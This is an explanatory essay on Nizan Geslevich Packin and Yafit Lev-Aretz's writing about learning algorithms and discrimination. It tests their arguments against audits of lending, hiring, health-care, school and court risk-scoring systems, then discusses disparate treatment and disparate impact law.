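# Nizan Geslevich Packin and Yafit Lev-Aretz on learning algorithms and discrimination

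## What do Packin and Lev-Aretz argue, and how can an algorithm discriminate without intent?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer program used to rank or sort people puts members of one group, such as a race or a sex, at a disadvantage. This can happen even if nobody intended it and the program has no record of anyone's race or sex. Nizan Geslevich Packin and Yafit Lev-Aretz, who both teach law at Baruch College in New York, surveyed the problem in *Learning Algorithms and Discrimination* (2018). Geslevich Packin works on technology policy, consumer protection and financial regulation, according to the college. New York University lists information privacy, new financial technologies and algorithmic decision-making among Lev-Aretz's subjects.

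Edward Elgar published Packin and Lev-Aretz's chapter on 28 December 2018 in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, a twenty-five-chapter collection edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo. It is chapter 4 (pages 88 to 113), in the introductory part, before the specialist chapters on privacy, criminal law, patents and company law. Barfield and Pagallo also edited the second edition, published in 2025.

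In their chapter, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz argue that the changes artificial intelligence (AI) brings about among humans matter as much as whether humans or machines are stronger, the usual focus of discussion. They examine one of these changes, data-driven discrimination, including its origins, its extent and its treatment in law. They hold that "errors, biases, and opaqueness are endemic to AI systems" because such systems rely so heavily on data. They find it unclear whether, and how far, existing legal doctrines cover these biases. One doctrine they name is disparate impact, which prohibits neutral practices that burden a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

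Packin and Lev-Aretz give examples from finance, employment, healthcare, education and the legal system. They grant that AI has a reputation for improving human performance, streamlining work and saving money, but they see a risk in all five fields that it will make existing injustice routine. So they ask scholars to pay attention, companies to cooperate and regulators to keep watch as the technology comes into use.

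"Endemic" implies that a careful developer starts with the same faults as a careless one and has to work to remove them. Whether that is right depends on how the faults arise, and Packin and Lev-Aretz had set out an answer for one industry two years earlier.

### Lending on the strength of one's friends

In *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* (2016), Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz wrote about online lenders that judged borrowers by their social media. They used "social credit" to mean deciding on a loan based on a person's online ties and behaviour. This practice is unrelated to the Chinese government programme of the same name.

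The lenders had a respectable reason for wanting new data, because conventional credit scores depend on past borrowing. The article cites official figures of about 26 million Americans with no credit record and another 19.4 million whose records were too thin or out of date to score. Start-ups such as Lenddo and Kreditech offered to assess such applicants by their messages, tagged photos, searches, phone location and the size of their social network. Facebook patented a way of ranking people financially through their connections. The chief executive of FICO, the company behind the dominant American credit score, told the *Financial Times* that the number of times people write "wasted" in their profiles has some value in predicting whether they will repay. The article also mentions a man whose credit limit was cut by $7,000 because he shopped at stores popular with people who repaid badly.

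Packin and Lev-Aretz worried about three consequences. Lenders would look into the lives of an applicant's friends, who had not consented. Borrowers would have a reason to drop their poorer friends. And programs that nobody could question would decide who got credit. They proposed a limited "right to be unnetworked", which would restrict lenders' use of information about social ties. Part VI of the article is about the unquestionable programs, and the 2018 chapter recognisably developed from it. Both cover errors, biases and opacity, in similar wording. In 2016 they wrote that credit scoring was "systemizing existing discriminations", and in 2018 that AI as a whole risked "systemizing discrimination".

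### How a program arrives at a lending rule

A learning algorithm is a program that derives its decision rule from past cases, called training data, whereas older programs follow rules that people wrote by hand. A lender's training data includes what the lender knew about each earlier borrower on the day they applied and whether they repaid the loan. The program tries different weights for each piece of information, such as income, length of employment and postcode, until the resulting scores match the known repayments as closely as possible. The lender then applies those weights to new applicants.

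Conventional credit scoring works the same way. The article says it compares a would-be borrower's weighted characteristics with those of actual borrowers. The training data contain no outcome for people whom lenders turned away, because they never had the chance to repay, so the data reflect past lenders' beliefs about whom to trust.

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or the receipt of public assistance. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that largely reveals such a trait. Postcodes are the standard example, because in many cities people of different races live in different districts.

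With these four terms, we can explain how discrimination can arise without intent or prejudice on anyone's part. A developer leaves race out and asks only for a good prediction of default. If borrowers in some postcodes default more often, a rule that weights postcode heavily will predict better than one that doesn't. It will also rate everyone in those postcodes as a higher risk, including the people who would have repaid.

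Part VI of the article identifies four problems: inaccurate or unsuitable data, biased or limited modelling, learning that replaces human control, and opacity. They arise at different stages, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

### Inaccurate or unsuitable data

Large data collections from the internet contain errors and gaps, and the article warns, following the researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, that combining several collections makes this worse. For example, if one record in twenty is wrong in each of two sources, and the errors are independent, nearly one combined profile in ten contains an error.

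Other data are accurate but still unsuitable. People use social media to very different degrees, and some do not use it at all, so an inactive profile may indicate a poor credit risk or just someone who rarely posts. A program can also learn bias from past decisions. If loan officers once marked down applicants from a certain group, a program that treats their decisions as the right answers will mark down that group too. Packin and Lev-Aretz draw this point from Barocas and Selbst (2016), *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Finally, a very large data set will contain meaningless correlations. If a thousand irrelevant facts about borrowers are tested at the usual five per cent threshold, about fifty will appear to predict default.

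These warnings are sound, but most are general. The article gives no figure for how many loan applicants a social-media lender misjudged because its data were wrong. Its nearest evidence is a 2014 study by the property company Zillow and the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, which found that minority applicants were much more likely to be refused a mortgage. Bad data could explain that gap, but so could differences in income or savings, or prejudice at the bank, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

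### Biased or limited modelling

People building a model decide which data to collect, what the program should predict, how to group the cases and where to draw the line between yes and no. The article quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who say that developers' values enter at each of these steps. It then gives two examples of proxies that a developer might let through, the American ZIP code and the way customers log in to their bank accounts. The login method carries information about race because African Americans and Latinos were far more likely than others to use a mobile phone.

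The best numbers in Part VI bear on how much can depend on modelling choices alone, although Packin and Lev-Aretz use them for a slightly different purpose, to show that credit scores are arbitrary. They come from *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator. The CFPB wanted to know whether the score that people buy for themselves matches the one their lender buys. It took 200,000 credit files from each of the three national credit bureaus and compared the scores that different commercial formulas gave to the same file. To see whether the differences mattered, it sorted the scores into four bands of credit quality, with boundaries at 620, 680 and 740 on the FICO scale.

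Any two formulas put 73 to 80 per cent of consumers in the same band, 19 to 24 per cent one band apart, and 1 to 3 per cent two or more bands apart. This is why the article says that one consumer in five would get a score "meaningfully" different from the lender's, as the CFPB did when it announced the study. Fannie Mae, the giant buyer of American mortgages, generally would not take a loan to anyone with a FICO score under 620, so the lender's choice of formula could matter a great deal to a borrower near that score.

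However, the study supports less than the article takes from it. Both formulas used the same file, so their disagreement is not evidence of errors in the data. It is not evidence of bias either, because the CFPB looked for groups that one formula treated systematically worse than another did and found none. The CFPB did find a gap between groups, whichever formula was used. The typical consumer was at about the 35th percentile of scores in areas where most residents belonged to minorities, and at about the 53rd in areas with few minority residents. The bureau expressly did not address the causes of this gap. In an argument about discrimination, the gap is more troubling than the disagreement between formulas, because a borrower cannot escape it by finding a lender that uses a different formula.

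### Learning that displaces human control

Packin and Lev-Aretz then suppose that the data and the design are both as neutral as anyone could make them. Even so, they write, a learning algorithm is likely to infer race and sex, because rich data sets encode them in other facts, and it will make worse decisions for minorities as a result. Their claim that discrimination needs no intent rests mainly on this argument.

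In a simplified, invented example, a lender receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B. Of these applicants, 100 from A and 400 from B live in postcode X, and the rest live in postcode Y. The default rate is 12 per cent in X and 6 per cent in Y, and within each postcode it is the same for both groups. The lender loses money wherever more than 10 per cent of borrowers default, and its model uses only postcodes, so the lender refuses everyone in X and approves everyone in Y.

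| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in X, all refused | 100 | 400 |
| Applicants in Y, all approved | 400 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |
| Applicants who would have repaid | 464 | 446 |
| Of these, refused | 88 | 352 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 19% | 79% |

Across both postcodes, 7.2 per cent of group A would default, compared with 10.8 per cent of group B. This difference of less than four percentage points in risk leads to a difference of sixty points in approvals. Most of the people refused would have repaid. Among people who would have repaid, those in group B are about four times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

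The lender's data contain no mistake, and its prediction of 12 per cent for postcode X is correct for both groups. The model never had the applicants' group, so deleting it from the records would change nothing. Adding it would not help either, because knowing the group does not improve the prediction of default once the postcode is known. The lender needs better information about individuals, enough to tell the 88 per cent in X who repay from the 12 per cent who do not. That information is harder to get because the lender refuses everyone in X and so will collect no further repayment records there.

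Real data sets hold much more than a postcode, and Packin and Lev-Aretz cite a well-known experiment to show that ordinary data can reveal private traits. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Facebook "likes" of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person. They condensed some 56,000 different likes into 100 underlying patterns and used a standard regression to predict each trait from those patterns.

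The article reports accuracy of "eighty to ninety percent" for a list of traits running from ethnicity to happiness, but the actual results varied more widely. The model told African American from white users with 95 per cent accuracy, men from women with 93, gay from heterosexual men with 88, and Democrats from Republicans with 85. The figures were between 65 and 73 for smoking, drinking and drug use, and 60 for whether a user's parents had separated. Each percentage is the chance that the model would correctly tell apart two people drawn at random, one from each group, so guessing would score 50. Intelligence and happiness were measured differently, by how closely the predictions correlated with test scores. The correlation was 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for happiness, where 1 would be a perfect match.

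So the article overstates the weaker results and slightly understates the two that matter most for discrimination law, race and sex. The experiment also shows why removing obvious giveaways would not be enough. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues had classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on more common and vaguer signs, such as liking Britney Spears.

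Likes and status updates also predict income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used them to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Character, which the social-media lenders said they were measuring, seems harder to predict. A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found a correlation of 0.35 between online traces and conscientiousness. The scales differ, but a lender using this data to measure character would probably get a much clearer measure of race.

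Packin and Lev-Aretz incorrectly use the term "unsupervised machine learning" for programs that find trends in data and improve over time. Learning is usually called unsupervised when the training data contain no right answers and the program looks only for groupings or patterns. It is called supervised when each past case comes with a known outcome to predict. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the program improves over time or whether a human supervises it.

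Credit models are normally supervised. Most banks use them to predict default, which international banking rules define as payment ninety days late or a borrower unlikely to pay, according to the online textbook chapter *Regulatory and Legal Framework*. In a university thesis on customer loan defaults, Dornigg treats the choice of model as a choice among supervised methods and traces one of them, logistic regression, to a personal-loan model of 1989. The Facebook experiment combined unsupervised and supervised learning. It condensed the likes into patterns without using the traits, then learned to predict the traits from people whose traits the researchers already knew.

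The slip does little harm to the main point. A supervised model finds proxies at least as readily, because it keeps whatever helps to predict the outcome, and the invented lender above discriminated through simple supervised learning. But the word is misleading about human control. It suggests that the machine acted on its own, when in a supervised system like this lender's, people chose default as the outcome to predict, chose which past borrowers to learn from, and set the cut-off at one in ten. A court or a regulator can ask about those decisions, so the right term would have strengthened Packin and Lev-Aretz's case for holding lenders responsible.

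### Opacity

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz distinguish two layers of secrecy. Companies keep their code secret, and outsiders also do not know what data go in, which correlations the developers are looking for or what counts in the final score. Credit-scoring firms defend this by saying that competitors would copy a published formula and applicants would game it. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz accept that the commercial interest is genuine, but add that companies also do not want the public to call them racist. They consider the secrecy harmful because it lets firms collect and analyse what they like before a decision and leaves rejected applicants with nothing to contest afterwards. Even regulators often cannot fully understand or audit the models.

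Another kind of opacity has grown since 2016, as models have become too complicated for their own operators to follow. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, report that modern methods often predict default better than traditional regression, but that their lack of transparency limits their use in regulated settings. This is partly reassuring, because regulation has held back some of the opaque models that Packin and Lev-Aretz feared. However, they describe the lenders that prompted their article as loosely regulated, so the reassurance is weaker there.

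Unlike the other three problems, opacity does not by itself create a gap between groups. The postcode rule is simple enough to print on a card, and it still refuses 79 per cent of group B's good borrowers. Opacity hides the gap, because an applicant from postcode X learns only of their own refusal. To discover the difference between 80 and 20 per cent, someone would need every application and each applicant's group. A lender that never recorded the group, perhaps as a precaution against using it, could not make the comparison either.

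## What does the evidence show in the five fields the chapter covers?

Researchers have sometimes obtained the records needed to compare whole groups. Most of their results came after Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's 2018 chapter, so they are a fair test of its arguments. The largest recent audits cover lending and hiring, while there is the least evidence on education.

### Finance

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involved. Their main data were 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments and every variable the platform's risk model used. American law stops such lenders from asking about race, so the platform estimated it from surnames and locations. It estimated gender from first names.

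Coots and colleagues compared the profits on loans to each group, an idea they took from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so loans to every group should earn about the same. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has overcharged that group for its risk. A simple comparison of default rates would have misled them, because two groups can default at different rates even when the lender applies the same rule to both. If a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent, and most of those accepted have a risk of 2 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in another, the second group will default more often.

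Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 per cent for loans to men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their actual risk, then, women paid too much and Black borrowers too little. The result for women fits the worry about data-driven discrimination, but the result for Black borrowers goes against it.

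Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the gaps. The platform might have wanted lower returns from safer groups, but its own profit targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest. Those borrowers might also have shopped around more and accepted only cheap offers, but the gaps remained in a simulation where everyone took the first offer. The remaining explanation was the risk model. The platform withheld its scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's real interest rates showed the same pattern. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more than White ones, and women less than men.

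Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected both errors, which should also shrink the profit gaps. In the simulation, approval rates fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rose by 1.5 points for women. The average interest rate for Black borrowers rose by 0.8 points. However, a lender that used race and gender in this way would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

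Of the four problems in the 2016 article, this is closest to limited modelling. Unlike the postcode in the earlier example, the permitted variables here missed something about risk that differed between groups, and Coots and colleagues could not identify it. Their test also covers only prices, so a lender that rejected creditworthy Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass it.

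Older research on mortgages compared how minorities fare with online lenders and with lenders who meet their customers. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans on which a government-backed company or insurer carries the risk of default, so the lender has little credit-related reason to charge similar borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than others of equal risk, over $450 million a year in total. The gap was about as large at online lenders as elsewhere on loans destined for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it was smaller at online lenders on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

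*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from a switch to machine learning. In the researchers' model of the market, the switch widened the gap in interest rates but slightly narrowed the gap in refusals. A more powerful model can widen a gap by inferring race from other data, as Packin and Lev-Aretz feared in 2016, or by capturing more accurately how borrowers' finances relate to default. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to this greater accuracy, so preventing a model from inferring race would leave most of that change in place.

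Language models are a newer option for assessing loan applications. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a language model judged mortgage applications under typically Black and typically White names. The researchers found no significant difference in approvals after controlling for credit score, income, loan size and location. This is reassuring about names, but race can enter a decision in other ways.

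### Employment

The best-known hiring case is Amazon's. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had dropped an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. The case illustrates the problem of unsuitable training data, but Reuters relied on unnamed insiders and published no measurements.

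In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of invented applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and the model had to accept or reject each for a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

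Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably reversed the bias, though they did not test this. Because the paired applications differ only in the name, their method cannot detect a screener that disadvantages a group through schools, addresses or gaps in employment.

Real applicants do differ in such ways. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of more than three million of them, who submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics asked them to play online games that measure traits such as planning and appetite for risk. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least fifty of the employer's current staff from random players. The models used no names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

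Under American regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, because an employer hires for one job at a time. About 11 per cent of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, with a gap too large to put down to chance. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. The 5 per cent of positions that failed for Asian applicants received 15 per cent of their applications.

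This is stronger evidence of a proxy effect than any name experiment, because games contain no obvious clue to race. But it doesn't show that the models were unjustified. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of who would have done the job well, and could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. About 60 per cent of applicants also had no recorded race.

Public job agencies use such software too. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries from Barcelona's agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists. Men and women did equally well overall, but in mid-salary jobs women's shortlisting rate was 79 per cent of men's. People aged 55 and over were missing, though they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce.

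These gaps could come from the software or the staff, but no one can trace the cause. The vendor did not disclose how its search ranks people, even to the agency, and the agency did not record the keywords its staff typed or why they passed someone over.

### Health care

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients who need extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared each patient's score with how ill the patient was. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

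The developers had trained the software to predict a patient's future cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, it underestimated Black patients' need for care. When the researchers simulated giving places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

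This is the clearest case of biased modelling in the five fields, because the bias came from one human decision, the choice of what to predict. That also made it easy to fix. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers and tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

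Language models bring a different difficulty, because the treatment they recommend can depend far more on the choice of model than on the patient's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) starts from the finding that American doctors treat minority patients' pain less than White patients'. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the same written cases, changing the patient's identity. Within each model, few differences remained after statistical correction, and those that did favoured Black patients. But the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another.

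### Education

Colleges use predictions of who will graduate to decide whom to admit or support. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues built typical models of this kind from a national survey that followed 15,244 American students for ten years. Among students who earned a degree, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19 per cent of Black and 21 per cent of Hispanic students, but for 12 per cent of White and 6 per cent of Asian students. Among those who did not earn one, the models wrongly predicted success for 65 per cent of White students and 33 per cent of Black students.

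A college that used such scores for admission would turn away capable Black applicants more often than capable White ones. If it used them to offer tutoring, the same errors would leave struggling White students without help more often. Researchers built these models, so the figures show what standard methods produce from ordinary data and don't describe any college's actual system.

Wisconsin has for years used a system that predicts whether school pupils will graduate on time. The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that, according to the state's own review, false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils than for White ones. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's results in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but they could not rule out that it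 had no effect on graduation rates. They also calculated that the state could direct help just as well by choosing schools and districts, without individual scores, which would suggest that pupils were exposed to false alarms for little benefit.

### The legal system

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Race was not an input to the score. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

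| COMPAS in Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to get a bad score. The developer, Northpointe, replied in a paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) that the last row is the right test, because a judge sees the score and has to know what it means. By that test, a bad score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

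Both sides had their sums right, and simple arithmetic explains how. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and *v* the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. The score correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. Since these people are a fraction *v* of everyone flagged, the false alarms must amount to *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

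false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) shows that a score's false alarm rates have to differ between two groups if the groups reoffend at different rates but the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, and the same share of the people it flags in each go on to reoffend. For example, suppose a score misses 38 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, and 61 per cent of the people it flags in both go on to reoffend. With Broward County's reoffending rates, it would wrongly flag 42 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and 26 per cent of White ones.

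Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration, the requirement that each score correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Calibrated scores can have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. The same constraint applies to a human judge's estimates of risk.

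The same conflict arises outside the courts. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) report in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. In the lending audit, restoring calibration meant approving fewer Black applicants. So a gap in one measure doesn't prove on its own that a developer was careless, and somebody has to decide which error matters most. When a defendant faces jail, there is a strong case that false alarms do.

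ProPublica and Northpointe also both took the outcome data for granted. They counted new charges, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. If police charge Black residents more readily for the same conduct, a score can match the records perfectly and still overstate Black defendants' risk. This is again the problem of unsuitable data, and comparing error rates based on the same records cannot reveal it.

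### Is bias endemic, and are people any better?

In mortgage lending, decisions became fairer as automation spread. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared lenders' decisions in 2018 and 2019 with the recommendations of automated systems that do not use race. Lenders refused about 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the White rate. After allowing for credit scores, debts and the automated recommendation, 2 percentage points of the gap remained unexplained, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with the law, so software can explain only part of the improvement. The automated systems also recommended approval less often for Black applicants, mainly because of weaker finances that may reflect discrimination elsewhere.

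Hurlin and colleagues cite research on borrowers who applied for a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. It found strong racial discrimination in car loans, which involve dealing with a person, and none in the largely automated card decisions. This result is harder to explain by differences between borrowers, because the same people applied for both.

Evidence on bail is divided. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated an algorithm's choices on New York arrests and calculated that it could jail up to 42 per cent fewer people than judges did, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score. The score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions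 more accurate, and following it alone would have made them worse. Both results can be right, because the trial took place in a single county and tested a simpler score than the simulated one.

Hiring software was worse than people about repeatedly shutting out the same applicants, a problem that has little to do with average gaps between groups. Among pymetrics applicants who tried for ten positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that the software had recommended 4 per cent for none, more than chance would produce. They ran the same check on a field experiment that sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that one company's rejection did not make another's more likely. Firms that share a vendor can all reject a person because of the same flaw in its model, whereas a prejudiced manager affects only one firm's applicants.

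"Endemic" is therefore accurate in the sense that any of these systems may have a bias that its makers did not intend and have to look for, but not every system is biased, and the bias is not always against the same people. Hurlin and colleagues trained a range of credit models on one set of borrowers without using gender. By their tests, most of the models treated men and women alike, but some of the most flexible ones did not, and changing the technical settings of the training could change the result.

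An audit of one system is weak evidence about another. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one language model gave a weak résumé a lower score when it included a name, while another gave strong résumés higher scores when they included names. Even for a single system, results can change over time. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The published audits are also unrepresentative, because most depended on a company or agency agreeing to share its records. Firms with something to hide have little reason to volunteer, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that results like theirs will discourage other firms from doing so.

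## Does anti-discrimination law reach these decisions?

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not volunteer. In the United States, someone who sues over a biased decision has two main kinds of claim, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Lawyers disagree about how well either fits a learning algorithm, and since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, the more useful of the two.

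### Two kinds of claim

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Software can do this too. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, cite a program at iTutorGroup that automatically rejected job applicants because of their age. The company settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, for $365,000 in 2023. A lender that picked postcodes to keep out group B would be liable, but the lender in the postcode example only wanted to avoid defaults, so a disparate treatment claim against it would fail.

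The ban on disparate treatment can also block efforts to correct biased predictions. The lending audit by Coots and colleagues found that a model needed race and gender to price risk correctly, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in college admissions. If teachers write unfairly weak references for one racial group, only a program that has data on applicants' race can detect that those students later do better than their references suggest. It is not entirely clear whether the law would let a college use such a program.

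The disparate impact doctrine prohibits neutral practices that burden a protected group without good reason. It does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required diplomas and test scores. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz defined the doctrine in 2016 as a ban on procedures that favour one group over another, intentionally or not. Their definition omits the defendant's chance to justify the practice, and many cases about algorithms are likely to depend on that justification.

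*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and Congress wrote the impact test into Title VII in 1991. In 2015 the Court found that the Fair Housing Act, which covers homes and home loans, also allows impact claims. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit, does too. However, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement that Act, recognised an "effects test" from 1977 until 2026.

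Decisions by hospitals, colleges and courts are harder to challenge. Title VI of the 1964 Act forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it covers only intentional discrimination. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee also requires proof of discriminatory purpose. A Black patient whose needs the hospital software underestimated would therefore struggle to win on either ground.

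### The postcode rule in court

In an impact claim, the plaintiff first identifies a practice and shows that it causes a gap between groups. The defendant then has to justify the practice, which for an employer means showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the defendant refuses to adopt, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

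Under the postcode rule, group B's approval rate is a quarter of group A's. That is far below four-fifths, but the four-fifths rule of thumb applies to employment, and credit law has no fixed cut-off. The Supreme Court requires proof of cause, to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The lender might argue that it did not decide who lives where, but its rule turned a small difference in risk into a large difference in approvals, so the plaintiff should get past this step.

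The lender would then justify the rule by showing that lending in postcode X, where 12 per cent of borrowers default, would lose money. Barocas and Selbst warned about this defence in their 2016 article, arguing that a model's accuracy may be justification enough if it predicts something the defendant may legitimately care about, even where the pattern it has learned comes from past prejudice. They were writing about employment, but the argument applies at least as well to lending, because avoiding default is an obviously legitimate aim.

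The remaining issue is the alternatives. Suppose the lender can also check whether applicants paid their rent on time last year. In postcode X, half of each group paid on time, and 6 per cent of those people would default, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. The table assumes that all loans are the same size and break even at a 10 per cent default rate.

| Invented example | Group A approved | Group B approved | Borrowers who default | Profit (postcode rule = 100) |
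|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in X | 80% | 20% | 6% | 100 |
| Ignore postcodes and approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 9% | 50 |
| In X, approve those who paid rent on time | 90% | 60% | 6% | 150 |

Until 2026, the test under Regulation B was whether a less discriminatory method could reasonably meet the lender's business need equally well. Ignoring postcodes removes the gap but halves the profit, so the lender would object that it does not meet that need. Checking rent records passes the test easily, because it narrows the gap to thirty points and raises profit by half. A plaintiff who could prove those figures should win, although group B's approval rate would still be only two-thirds of group A's.

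They are hard to prove because the lender is not collecting new repayment records in X, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to have any.

### Why Packin and Lev-Aretz doubted the law

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz call the reach of existing doctrines unclear in their 2018 chapter, and in their 2016 article they give reasons to doubt disparate impact in particular. They accept that it could address the harms that social credit shares with ordinary credit scoring, but note that years of evidence about those harms had not led to reform of the whole system. Lawsuits had brought only limited repairs. For example, the insurer Allstate settled a claim that its credit scoring had discriminated against about five million African American and Hispanic customers, and agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models.

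Packin and Lev-Aretz also thought it was unclear whether anyone could use an impact argument against an algorithm. They expected proof to be extremely complicated, because a plaintiff would need the source code, the programmers' notes and logs, and algorithms that companies protect as trade secrets.

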